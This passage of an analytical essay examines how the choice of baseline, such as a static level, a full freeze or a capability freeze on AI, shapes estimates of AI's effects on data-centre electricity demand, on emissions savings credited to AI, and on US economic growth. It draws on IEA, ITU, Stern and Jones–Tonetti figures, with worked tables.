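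The 420 TWh for 2030 seems high for US AI alone. It would be about 80 percent of the 525 TWh estimated above for AI-focused data centres worldwide, whereas Kamiya and Coroamă put the US share of all data-centre electricity at around 40 percent in 2023. To match observed statistics, Kim and colleagues had doubled the figure they found in the literature for electricity per unit of computing. The 420 TWh would be more plausible if it covered all American data centres, including those that mostly do work other than AI.

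The assumption that γ stays fixed matters even more for 2050. The paper reports that leading AI chips have become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. In its "Rapid" scenario, data-centre performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity use falls to levels the paper describes as implausibly low. In a slower scenario, improvement reduces use by less. The 830 TWh figure therefore depends on one combination of assumptions. The paper offers it as a reference point and explicitly declines to give a single forecast.

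GCAM also takes economic growth as an input. In the model, richer people buy more AI computing, but AI doesn't make anyone richer, so both runs have the same national income. Comparing them gives an estimate of the electricity that AI computing adds to a given economy. The estimate leaves out the extra demand that AI-driven growth would create, which the IEA put at 1 to 4 percent of world energy.

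### The years when demand stayed flat

Some forecasts of computers' electricity use have been far too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the American electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. US data centres more than doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2008, but only to about 2 percent of the national total, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Huber and Mills also expected the internet to require more coal power, but American coal generation had fallen by nearly two thirds by 2023.

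Andrae and Edler made a similar mistake in 2015. They expected data centres to use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, and nearly 8,000 TWh in their worst case. They had multiplied the growth of internet traffic by an assumed amount of electricity per unit of data. But a data centre's electricity use depends mostly on how much its servers compute and store, and traffic can grow much faster than either. If viewers switch to sharper video, for instance, traffic can double with little extra computing. In 2020, Andrae cut the expected figure to 974 TWh, which happens to be close to what the IEA projects today.

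Data centres' electricity use rose by only about 6 percent from 2010 to 2018. Demand for digital services grew rapidly, but servers became more efficient, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large data centres that waste less power on cooling. Anyone who concludes from this that data centres would use about the same amount of electricity in 2030 without AI is assuming that these gains would have continued.

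Data centres probably can't keep repeating their past efficiency gains. A company can move out of an inefficient server room only once, and the savings from better cooling have a limit. If a data centre uses 1.1 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, even perfect cooling and power supply would save only 9 percent of its electricity.

Data-centre electricity use also began to grow faster before AI was a large part of it. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that it rose by 50 to 80 percent between 2018 and 2023, or 8 to 13 percent a year. Their figures imply a rise from about 205 TWh to 340 TWh. AI used 30 to 50 TWh in 2023, so even if it used nothing in 2018, it accounted for only about 30 percent of the increase. All other computing rose from about 205 to 300 TWh, or almost 8 percent a year, which is ten times the growth rate of the flat years.

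Ordinary computing might not keep growing so fast, since part of that rise may have been a single jump when the pandemic moved work, shopping and entertainment online between 2020 and 2022. But anyone who assumes a flat baseline now has to explain why the efficiency gains would have come back. Over the five years to 2030, the electricity use of ordinary data centres would rise from 310 to about 320 TWh at the growth rate of the 2010s, and to about 455 TWh at 8 percent a year. The 425 TWh inferred from the IEA's projection implies growth of 6.5 percent a year.

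Fan and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria built the same uncertainty into projections to 2050. They compared data-centre electricity use with a United Nations index of digital infrastructure, skills and public services. A 1 percent rise in the index went with a 0.5 percent fall in electricity use between 2010 and 2017, but with a 7.5 percent rise between 2020 and 2024. If the index rises by 10 percent, the earlier relationship implies that electricity use falls by about 5 percent, and the later one implies that it roughly doubles.

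They applied both relationships to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five standard scenarios of population, income and politics that climate researchers use. In the middle scenario, data centres use about 2,500 TWh in 2050, with a range from 770 to 4,300 TWh. In North America and Europe, uncertainty about efficiency and demand within the data-centre sector produces a wider range of estimates than the differences between the five scenarios. The reverse is true in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, where the industry is younger. So even a careful forecast of population and income does little to narrow the baseline estimate for the regions where much of the computing takes place.

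The evidence for the two relationships is thin, with only about half a dozen regions in each period, and the paper presents them as a way to build scenarios, not as reliable statistics. The lower end of the range also includes AI, because all the projections start from the IEA's estimates for 2030, which already include the AI boom. It is lower because it assumes that efficiency gains outpace growth in demand after that. Subtracting 770 from 4,300 TWh would therefore give the effect of different efficiency and demand trends, with AI included in both.

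In Fan and colleagues' middle scenario, North American data centres use around 1,200 TWh in 2050. A widely used buildings model projects only 987 TWh for all the region's commercial buildings, which are supposed to include data centres. Long-range forecasts can thus leave out most of AI's growth because nobody has updated the sector it belongs to. An analyst who adds AI's demand to such a forecast is less likely to count it twice than one who adds it to a recent forecast that already includes AI.

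### The IEA projection against three baselines

The IEA's projection that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030 can represent the world with AI. The table compares it with today's level, a full freeze and a capability freeze, with both freezes starting at the end of 2025. All figures are in TWh, and the effect is 950 minus the baseline total.

| Baseline for 2030 | Other computing | AI | Total | Effect of AI |
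|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level (static) | 310 | 175 | 485 | 465 |
| Full freeze | 425 | 125 | 550 | 400 |
| Capability freeze | 425 | 250 | 675 | 275 |

Most of the numbers depend on assumptions, some of them little more than guesses:

- AI-focused data centres used 175 TWh in 2025 and will use 525 TWh in 2030, as estimated above from two editions of the IEA's forecast.
- Everything in an AI-focused data centre counts as AI, and nothing elsewhere does. In reality, operators also run some AI on ordinary servers.
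- Other computing grows to 425 TWh with or without further AI, so AI takes no chips or grid connections from it and doesn't make it more efficient.
- Companies used 50 of the 175 TWh in 2025 to develop new models, and this use stops with the freeze. The split is a guess.
- Serving the users of existing models takes the remaining 125 TWh. This stays constant in the full freeze and doubles by 2030 in the capability freeze. The doubling is also a guess.
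- No electricity user outside data centres consumes more or less because of AI.

The assumption about developing new models keeps the baseline consistent with the freeze, because leaving AI's electricity use at 175 TWh would include training runs for better models that never arrive. How much training would stop depends on the cause of the freeze. A government ban on better models would end most training, but if researchers had run out of good ideas, companies might keep training models for years, using a lot of electricity, before they realised it.

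The spread of existing models is the most uncertain part of the capability freeze. The IEA says that major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier, and much of that growth could continue with the models of 2025. But electricity use per task has been falling steeply. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If each task needed a tenth as much as before, they could have done fifteen times as many tasks of the same kind. At the same time, people have been moving to uses that need more electricity. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as answering a simple text question.

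If efficiency gains exactly offset the wider use of existing models, serving users would still take 125 TWh, and the effect of further progress would be 400 TWh, as in the full freeze. If the electricity used by existing models tripled, the effect would fall to 150 TWh. The estimated effect can therefore differ by 250 TWh, more than half of what all data centres used in 2025, depending on guesses about how people would use existing models.

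Past efficiency gains also affect the estimate for the full freeze. If ordinary computing returned to the slow growth of the 2010s, it would use only 320 TWh in 2030, and AI's effect would be about 505 TWh. If ordinary computing grew 8 percent a year, AI's effect would be about 370 TWh. Existing AI users could also need less electricity. If chips became 1.3 times as efficient each year and operators replaced all the old ones, the same work would take about 34 TWh instead of 125 TWh after five years. That alone would raise AI's effect to roughly 490 TWh. But AI demand pays for much of this chip development, so an analyst who freezes AI can't simply assume that its chips would keep improving at the same rate.

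### What a grid planner needs, and what a critic needs

A grid planner mostly needs to know the gross load, because power lines have to carry all the electricity data centres draw, whether or not someone else would have used it. World totals are of little help because the load is so concentrated. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world electricity use will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. The 465 TWh from data centres is less than 9 percent of that increase, and most of the rest comes from industry, vehicles, air conditioning and other uses that would also grow without AI. In the United States, though, data centres account for about half of the expected growth in demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Many planners there have little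 recent experience with growing demand. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026) notes that electricity use in advanced economies is rising after 15 years of stagnation.

The planner also has to know how much power data centres will draw at the busiest hour, and annual totals can be misleading. TRT Haber gives the world's data-centre capacity as 120 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about 1,050 TWh, more than twice what data centres used in 2025. The IEA explains that operators often request larger connections than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually, and not every planned data centre gets built. A planner who adds up all the requests may leave the region paying for lines and power plants that nobody uses, but if she plans for average demand over the year, the grid may fail at the peak. AI data centres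 can also change their power use by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which annual totals do not show.

The planner can still use a freeze to test her investments, by asking whether a new power plant would be needed if AI progress stopped soon after she approved it. On the table's assumptions, data centres worldwide would use 675 TWh in 2030 with a capability freeze, about 30 percent less than the IEA projects. In the regions with the most AI data centres, demand would fall even further below projections. But she would be using the freeze as a forecast, so she also has to ask how likely it is.

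A critic who says that AI is driving up electricity use needs a figure for the demand that AI adds. The full 950 TWh is too high because it includes other uses of data centres, such as email and video streaming. The 525 TWh for AI-focused data centres is a better figure, but it equals AI's effect only if, without AI, people would do nothing else with the chips, the power or their time. The table's figure for the demand added by further development and use of AI is 400 TWh. If the critic accepts today's models and objects only to building better ones, the figure is 275 TWh, though the evidence would allow anything from 150 to 400 TWh.

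None of these figures supports the case for stopping a particular data centre, since the operator may build it in the next county instead. Refusing the permit can still matter a great deal to people who live beside the proposed power lines.

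## Emissions savings credited to AI

AI's electricity use causes emissions, but AI can reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by running a building's heating more efficiently. Two prominent estimates of the emissions AI could save worldwide in 2035 are 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) and 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Each estimate depends heavily on its baseline, which researchers in this field often call the reference.

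### Calculating a saving

Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment*, compare an application without AI, M₁, with the same application with AI, M₂. For instance, M₁ could be an ordinary office building and M₂ the same building with AI controlling the heating. The change in environmental impact is

Δ(M₂|M₁) = LCA(M₂) − LCA(M₁)

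LCA stands for life cycle assessment, which adds up the impacts of making, using and discarding everything involved. A negative Δ means that the AI version does less harm. The saving is Δ with its sign reversed, which the paper splits into

saving ≈ S − E − O

where S is the saving before counting the AI's own footprint, E is the impact of the energy the AI uses, and O covers its other impacts, such as making the chips. If the ordinary building emits 50 tonnes a year, and the AI version emits 43 tonnes plus 1 tonne from sensors and servers, the saving is 50 − 43 − 1 = 6 tonnes. An analyst whose figure for the AI version is already 44 tonnes must not subtract the last tonne again.

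Researchers often leave out E and O. Ligozat and colleagues checked papers cited in a well-known survey of machine learning for climate action. About half contained no environmental evaluation, and none counted the impact of the AI itself. Elsewhere, they found a more careful study of smart thermostats by Bracquené, De Bock and Duflou. In that study, the devices almost always saved more energy than they needed over their lifetimes, but the calculation left out the training of the model that predicts when people are at home.

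The formula doesn't determine what M₁ should be. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, addresses this in its standard Recommendation L.1480. According to *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts, including the rebound effect*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, the reference is what the user does without the digital solution or with a previous one. So if an office already has programmable thermostats, the reference should be the office using those thermostats. The *Carbon Footprint Methodology Report* from AIOTI, a European industry association for connected devices, likewise compares a site that already uses digital technology with the same site using a more advanced version.

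ITU's L.1480 (2022) defines first-order effects as the footprint of the digital equipment, and second-order effects as the direct results of using it, such as lower heating bills. It calls the second-order effect minus the footprint the "net second order effect", and treats wider changes in behaviour as higher-order effects. The revised edition, *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (ITU, 2025), also covers net second-order and higher-order effects.

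The 2022 edition also distinguishes actual reductions in emissions from what the ITU calls "lesser increases". Suppose a growing factory emits 100 tonnes today and will emit 110 next year with AI, or 120 without it. AI saves 10 tonnes against the dynamic baseline of 120, but the factory still emits 10 tonnes more than it does today. A company that advertises only the saving will lead many readers to think its emissions fell.

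### Two estimates for 2035

The lower estimate comes from the Widespread Adoption Case in IEA's *AI and climate change*, which puts the saving at 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopt existing AI applications. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10 percent of the energy, better routes and driving can save 5 to 10 percent, and a better fuel mix in cement production can save a little over 2 percent. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring about by 2035.

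The reference world in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) follows governments' current policies. Power plants and vehicles change as those policies take effect, and data centres keep growing. The agency leaves out only the savings from wider use of AI in the energy system. The reference world still includes the data centres and their emissions, so it is not a world without AI, or even one in which AI stops improving.

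The IEA also expects a world fairly close to this baseline. It sees no momentum towards adoption on the scale of its Widespread Adoption Case, and warns that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies lack data, digital equipment and skilled staff, and some face regulatory or security restrictions. The 1,400 million tonnes, about 4 percent of energy-sector emissions, is therefore a potential saving under widespread adoption, not a forecast of AI's effect.

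The potential saving is four times what all data centres would emit in 2035 in the agency's main case, which implies about 350 million tonnes for the data centres. Subtracting this from the saving would leave about 1,050 million tonnes, but it's unclear what the result would measure. Someone deciding whether to install AI heating controls should subtract only the controls' own emissions, not those of video streaming and chatbots. An assessment of AI as a whole should subtract the emissions from everything AI uses, and also count the AI applications that raise emissions, for example by making oil and gas cheaper to produce.

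*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the higher estimate, with savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. This covers all greenhouse gases, measured in CO2 equivalent, in three sectors that produce nearly half of global emissions.

| Sector | What AI changes by 2035 | Saving (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
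| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more vehicles, and electric cars gain another 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |

Nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about food. At the upper end, AI makes alternative proteins better to eat and as cheap as meat and dairy in every category.

To estimate adoption, Stern and colleagues rated each technology's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility in 2035, with and without AI, on a five-step scale from dark red to dark green. They then converted each combination of ratings into a market share, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the history of similar technologies. On such a curve, the effect of an improvement depends on how popular the product would have been anyway. The same step up a standard S-curve can raise a market share from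 5 to 12 percent, from 38 to 62, or from 95 to 98. AI therefore adds almost nothing to the adoption of solar and wind power in the estimate, because both are already cheap and attractive without it. A small error in the no-AI rating for alternative proteins, however, could change the result a lot. Other researchers can't easily check the ratings, because the data are available only on request.

The reference world in this estimate assumes that governments meet their announced climate pledges, many of which go further than their current policies. This probably makes the electricity figure conservative, because extra wind and solar power would replace more coal and gas if governments broke their pledges. The assumed gain of up to 20 percent is harder to judge. AI can't increase the amount of wind, so much of the gain would have to come from wasting less power when the grid is full. The possible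 gain therefore depends on how much power the grid of 2035 would waste without AI, and new batteries and power lines would also reduce that waste.

Stern and colleagues put the emissions from data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which would leave a net saving of 1.6 to 5.0 billion. They count the electricity for all of AI's activities, but among AI's effects on other emissions they count only the reductions, and they acknowledge leaving out its effects on emission-intensive activities. Their comparison shows that the selected uses could outweigh AI's electricity emissions, not that AI as a whole would reduce emissions.

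The two estimates overlap too little to be used to check each other. The IEA's estimate covers energy use in industry, transport and buildings, while most of the saving in the other estimate comes from power generation and food.

### One building on two electricity grids

A single office building is the simplest example of how the choice of reference works. The office uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year for heating and cooling, and AI control cuts this by 10 percent, the figure the IEA gives. The AI uses 500 kWh a year, and making its equipment causes 100 kg of emissions for each year of use. The office could be on a dirty grid, which emits 500 grams of CO2 per kWh, or a clean one, which emits 50, the level the UK government (2025) wants Britain's grid to fall below by 2030. Apart from the IEA and UK figures, the numbers are invented.

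| Comparison | Dirty grid: kg saved a year | Clean grid: kg saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic controls without AI | 4,650 | 375 |
| Programmable controls without AI | 1,150 | 25 |
| Programmable controls, and warmer rooms with AI | 850 | −5 |

In the first row, AI gets credit for the full 10,000 kWh. In the second, ordinary programmable controls would have saved 7,000 kWh, so AI adds only 3,000. Older software is the substitute here, as canals were in the argument about railroads. But a substitute belongs in the reference only if the owner would have used it. If the building had gone twenty years without a timer and its owner had no plans to buy one, the first row is the right one, even though a timer could have achieved most of the savings.

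A cleaner grid reduces the saving in every row because each kWh saved avoids less CO2. Emissions from running the AI also fall, but those from making its equipment stay at 100 kg in this example, so they matter more. If the dirty grid steadily became as clean as the other over ten years, the controls in the second row would save about 5.9 tonnes in total. A static baseline that kept the grid dirty would give 11.5 tonnes, nearly twice as much.

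The effect reverses if the building burns gas for heat. Saving 3,000 kWh of gas avoids about 600 kg of CO2 on either grid, while the AI's electricity use emits 250 kg on the dirty grid and 25 kg on the clean one. After also subtracting the equipment's emissions, the net saving is 250 kg on the dirty grid and 475 kg on the clean one. For the same reason, AI that speeds up the switch from petrol to electric cars saves more as the grid gets cleaner.

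Using the grid's average emissions can also give the wrong savings, because power companies don't cut back all their plants equally when demand falls. On a mostly clean grid, they may turn down a gas plant that emits 400 grams per kWh, in which case the controls in the second row save 900 kg instead of 25. Ligozat and colleagues recognise that their method, which assigns each product a share of existing impacts, isn't suitable for AI deployed on a large scale. Analysts then need a "consequential" assessment, which tracks how the rest of the economy responds. That is much harder, since widespread AI might lead to new mines or more use of fossil-fuel plants.

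The UK government expects AI computing to cause between 34 and 123 million tonnes of emissions over the ten years to 2035. The low figure assumes low demand and a grid that gets clean quickly, while the high figure assumes high demand and slow progress on the grid.

The last row of the table includes a *rebound effect*, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. Here the occupants use a fifth of the energy saving to warm their rooms further, which on the clean grid turns a tiny saving into a tiny loss. They might also spend the money they save on a flight, whose emissions would occur far outside the building. Life cycle assessments usually miss the warmer rooms because they compare the environmental impacts of providing a fixed service, such as heating one square metre to 20°C for a year. Fogel similarly kept the amount of freight fixed.

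Rebound can be much larger in transport. If AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10 percent and people drive 4 percent further, fuel use falls by 6.4 percent. If they drive 12 percent further, it rises slightly. The IEA warns that passengers might switch from public transport to self-driving cars, and that rebound effects like this could cancel the savings in its Widespread Adoption Case, but it doesn't estimate an upper limit for these effects. Stern and colleagues leave rebound out too, and point out that it can also help the climate, for example if the energy saved powers carbon capture equipment. Warmer rooms and easier travel are benefits, but they don't belong in a figure for avoided emissions.

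Rebound across a whole economy is even harder to isolate. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (Devarakota, Tsesmetzis and colleagues, 2025), a review by Shell staff, describes two of the company's scenarios. In "Surge", AI increases economic growth and energy demand while also speeding up the move to clean energy. In "Archipelagos", AI development runs into obstacles. Archipelagos is a poor slower-AI baseline for Surge because those obstacles come from trade restrictions and worries about resource security and borders, which would affect emissions even if AI didn't exist. Subtracting one scenario's emissions from the other's would therefore credit AI with the effects of open trade.

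### When events overtake the reference

Climate researchers have long argued over RCP8.5, a reference scenario that stopped being plausible. Published around 2011, it described a future with very high emissions and no climate policy, and many later studies presented it as "business as usual". In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it had become very unlikely. It needed coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and led to almost 5°C of warming. They thought existing policies put the world on course for around 3°C. The IEA's more recent figure, for policies in place in October 2024, is 2.4°C.

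Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They noted that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 percent of it, and argued that it was still useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. That is a reasonable case for using it to study the effects of severe warming, but the match with past emissions does little to make the scenario's later growth in coal believable.

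Using an outdated no-policy scenario to measure savings can also overstate them. Suppose a country would emit 80 units in 2035 with no climate policy, 50 with the laws it has already passed, and 45 with those laws and a new technology. The technology saves 5 units, but an analyst who compares against the no-policy scenario will report 35, including 30 that come from the laws. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Neill Grant and colleagues examined how researchers use reference scenarios and concluded that different policy questions call for different ones. A no-policy scenario can help estimate what all climate policy has achieved, but it is a poor reference for estimating what a new measure would add.

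Forecasts of AI's emissions savings become outdated as their baselines do. Stern and colleagues cite a 2019 study by PwC and Microsoft, which estimated that AI could cut emissions by 1.5 to 4 percent by 2030, compared with the 2030 that people expected in 2019. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since then, so anyone using the figure today would need to recalculate it first.

A fixed reference is still useful because it makes studies comparable. In the building example, a controller tested on the dirty grid appears to save 46 times as much as an identical one tested on the clean grid, if both replace programmable controls. A buyer comparing the two studies would choose the wrong product, or at least choose for the wrong reason. With a common reference, differences between the results come from the controllers. Changing the reference every year also makes it hard to see whether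 the technology is improving.

Analysts can meet both needs by reporting the energy saved against a fixed standard building, which is useful for ranking products, and the emissions avoided against an up-to-date forecast, which matter for the climate. When they update the forecast, they should include new laws, prices and power plants but keep the original date after which it assumes no further AI development.

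### Wider use or better AI

The IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes doesn't depend on further AI progress. It counts only existing applications, so companies could achieve the whole saving in a capability freeze by continuing to adopt them. In a full freeze they would achieve none of it. The figure is a good argument for using present systems in factories and boiler rooms, but not for building more capable models.

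About 2.2 billion tonnes of the savings estimated by Stern and colleagues come from running electricity grids better and sharing cars, which present systems could plausibly help with. The remaining 1.0 to 3.2 billion tonnes depend mostly on better proteins and batteries that AI has yet to help discover. Stern and colleagues say they consider AI "in its current format", and researchers can already use AI to search for both, so a capability freeze wouldn't rule these discoveries out, though nobody knows how many of them would need better models.

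The slow adoption of existing AI tools suggests that capability isn't currently the main obstacle. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports a newer IEA estimate that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 percent of the world's final energy use, if deployment scales up. The IEA also finds that proven applications could lower energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points, but that a lack of skills and data is holding companies back. For example, a factory with no usable records of its energy use would need to install meters before a better model could help much.

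Better AI could still speed up adoption by doing some of the missing specialists' work, such as cleaning up data or setting up the controls. Suppose companies would achieve a tenth of the IEA's potential saving of 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 with today's AI, and three tenths with better AI. Further progress would then save 280 million tonnes that year. The emissions from developing and running the better models would be subtracted from that figure, not from the full potential saving.

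## US economic growth: whether 2 percent a year is the world without AI

Forecasts of electricity use and emissions start from a forecast of economic growth, which needs its own baseline. For the United States, the obvious baseline seems to be 2 percent a year, which is about how fast income per person, adjusted for inflation, has grown for 150 years. Income fell far below that trend in the Great Depression but was back on it a decade later. Many people will therefore credit AI with the extra percentage point if growth rises to 3 percent in the 2030s, and conclude that AI made no difference if growth stays at 2 percent.

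This comparison is better than a static baseline because it allows for economic growth without AI. But it assumes that whatever produced 2 percent growth in the past would have continued to do so. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, thinks this assumption may be wrong.

### Why growth might fall without a new technology

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones starts from the puzzle that although Americans have adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet since 1870, "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate" of the economy (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2026). A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent a year.

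Jones suggests that great inventions kept growth from falling, although the steady growth rate could also mean that even great inventions do little for growth. Within any one technology, useful new ideas get harder to find. Once every factory and home has electric power, there is less left to gain from electricity, and growth slows until people start exploiting something new. If so, the steady line on the chart comes from a series of technologies, each taking over as the gains from the last one shrank. AI might then be the next in the series and hold growth at 2 percent for another fifty years. In a podcast interview introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones called this a hypothesis that makes sense of the data, and added that nobody has firmly established it.

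Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only until everyone has it. If electric light made the economy 5 percent more productive and took 20 years to spread, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards, although the economy would stay 5 percent richer. Baily and colleagues think general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, add to growth for longer because they lead to many further inventions. Jones accepts this, but expects those further inventions to get harder too.

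His paper with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, turns the idea into an equation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the stock of ideas, Q, grows at the rate

growth of Q = q × R / Q³

where R is spending on research and q is a constant. If the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. Put in yearly terms, research spending has to rise by about 3 percent a year just to keep ideas growing by 1 percent. The American economy can manage that in the model, because income per person grows by 2 percent, the population grows by 1 percent, and research gets a fixed share of the total. But if research spending grew by only 2 percent a year, the growth of ideas would gradually slow to about two thirds of a percent.

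In a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones argued that living standards depend in the long run on how many people are looking for ideas. If the population grows more slowly than it used to, the 2 percent trend may therefore not last, even if technologies are as fruitful as ever.

The historical record can't confirm the hypothesis, because it doesn't show how the economy would have grown without the inventions. Growth would have followed the same straight line if the inventions had been easy to replace. Without electricity, engineers might have put their effort into better steam engines and gas lighting, much as Fogel argued that merchants would have used boats without railroads. Jones notes that growth has slowed in the last couple of decades, which fits his argument, but those decades also include a financial crisis and a pandemic.

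A freeze on AI would also remove only one possible next general-purpose technology. Researchers would still work on new medicines, batteries and materials, and they would have some of the money and engineers that AI now attracts. So even if Jones is right that growth would fall without a new general-purpose technology, it might fall less if only AI stopped improving.

### Twenty-five years against three baselines

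Suppose income per person is 100 today. After 25 years, it would be 164 if AI keeps growth at 2 percent a year and 185 if AI raises growth to 2.5 percent. The table compares both outcomes with three baselines. The 1 percent growth rate without AI is invented, because nobody knows how far growth would fall.

| Growth without further AI | Income in year 25 | Effect if AI keeps growth at 2% | Effect if AI raises growth to 2.5% |
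|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 164 | 0 | 21 |
| Slides steadily from 2% to 1% | 145 | 19 | 40 |
| Drops to 1% at once | 128 | 36 | 57 |

If AI keeps growth at 2 percent, it has no effect measured against the first baseline, but it makes people 28 percent richer than they would have been under the last. The middle row is closest to Jones's argument, since the gains from a technology diminish gradually. In that row, AI that keeps growth at its historical rate adds 19 units, almost as much as AI that raises growth above 2 percent adds against the first baseline.

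This makes the effect of AI hard to measure from national statistics. If growth is still 2 percent in 2050, AI may have had no effect on it or may have prevented a long decline. Showing that AI prevented a decline would take other evidence, for example that industries with little use for AI had slowed down while similar ones with more use for it had not.

Jones describes steady 2 percent growth as the pessimistic case and doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. He told an audience in San Francisco that he finds the argument for faster growth over the next 25 years persuasive.

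### What Jones and Tonetti simulate

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how quickly automation could raise growth. Their model divides production into tasks that are all essential, and they compare the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If a phone company can design phones instantly but still needs people to assemble and repair them, it can sell only as many as those people can assemble and repair.

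The model's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output limited. If tasks that account for a share *s* of national product become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. They assume that work done at a computer makes up roughly a third of all work. Even if machines did a third of all work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 19 percent at the same σ. These results depend heavily on σ. For the same third, output would rise by 50 percent if σ were 0.5 and more than triple if σ were 0.75.

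Over time, machines take over more tasks from people. This automation helps researchers find new ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over further tasks. Jones and Tonetti ran two main versions of this process. In one, machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

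| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income above the "initial trend" at that later date | about 13% | about 140% |

In the computer version, income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Growth also speeds up in the other version, but so slowly that hardly anyone would notice for decades. The paper puts income 13 percent above the trend in 2060, but its own growth rates imply a lead of only about 5 percent in that year and 13 percent around 2075. The March draft describes its numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster version reaches 13 percent, the figure that Bayesian Investor's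 *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives for 2040.

The "initial trend" in the last row is a line on which income per person grows by 2 percent a year forever. Comparing a simulation with this line shows how much richer people are because growth accelerates, but not how much richer they are because of AI. The model has no separate AI sector and treats AI as the latest kind of automation, so the 13 percent also includes gains from ordinary robots and software. More importantly, the comparison leaves out automation's contribution to the first 2 percentage points of annual growth, even though automation accounts for most of that growth in the model.

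Another reason for some caution about the faster version is that it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the real economy's rate at the time. Even if growth stayed at 4.2 percent, income would be 53 percent above the trend after 20 years. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them.

Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers, and therefore expects even faster growth, of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, the tasks that machines can't do. Economists expect these tasks to hold back everything else, while people in the AI industry expect few of them to remain. This dispute is about growth with AI. Two people could agree on that and still disagree about AI's effect, if one expected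 growth without AI to stay at 2 percent and the other expected it to fall.

### Stopping automation in 1950

A calculation in the same paper comes much closer to a freeze. Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast productivity would have grown if no further tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. For example, a factory that had automated its welding but not its painting by 1950 would have got better welding machines, while people would have continued painting by hand.

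They measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that doesn't come from more workers, better education or more equipment. In their model,

TFP growth = s × (machines' lead) + everything else

where s is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and the machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American business since 1950, s has averaged 35 percent and the lead is at least 3.6 points a year. Everything else comes to about −0.1, so TFP growth is roughly 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1, or 1.2 percent a year.

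If automation stops, s falls because the tasks that machines already do keep getting cheaper, and people spend less of their income on them and more on the tasks that still need workers. By 2023, s would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, so further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. TFP growth would have been lower by about 1.0 percentage point a year on average, which is 87 percent of the total.

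This supports a baseline that slopes down, and the same method gives a rough estimate of the slope. Suppose automation stopped today, with s at 42 percent and the pace of automation at its past average of 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Under the formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to single industries, s would fall to about 21 percent after 25 years. TFP growth would then be about 0.8 percentage points lower than with continued automation. Because the decline is gradual, the average loss over the 25 years would be only about 0.4 points a year. A freeze on AI alone would presumably reduce growth by less than that, since other kinds of automation would continue.

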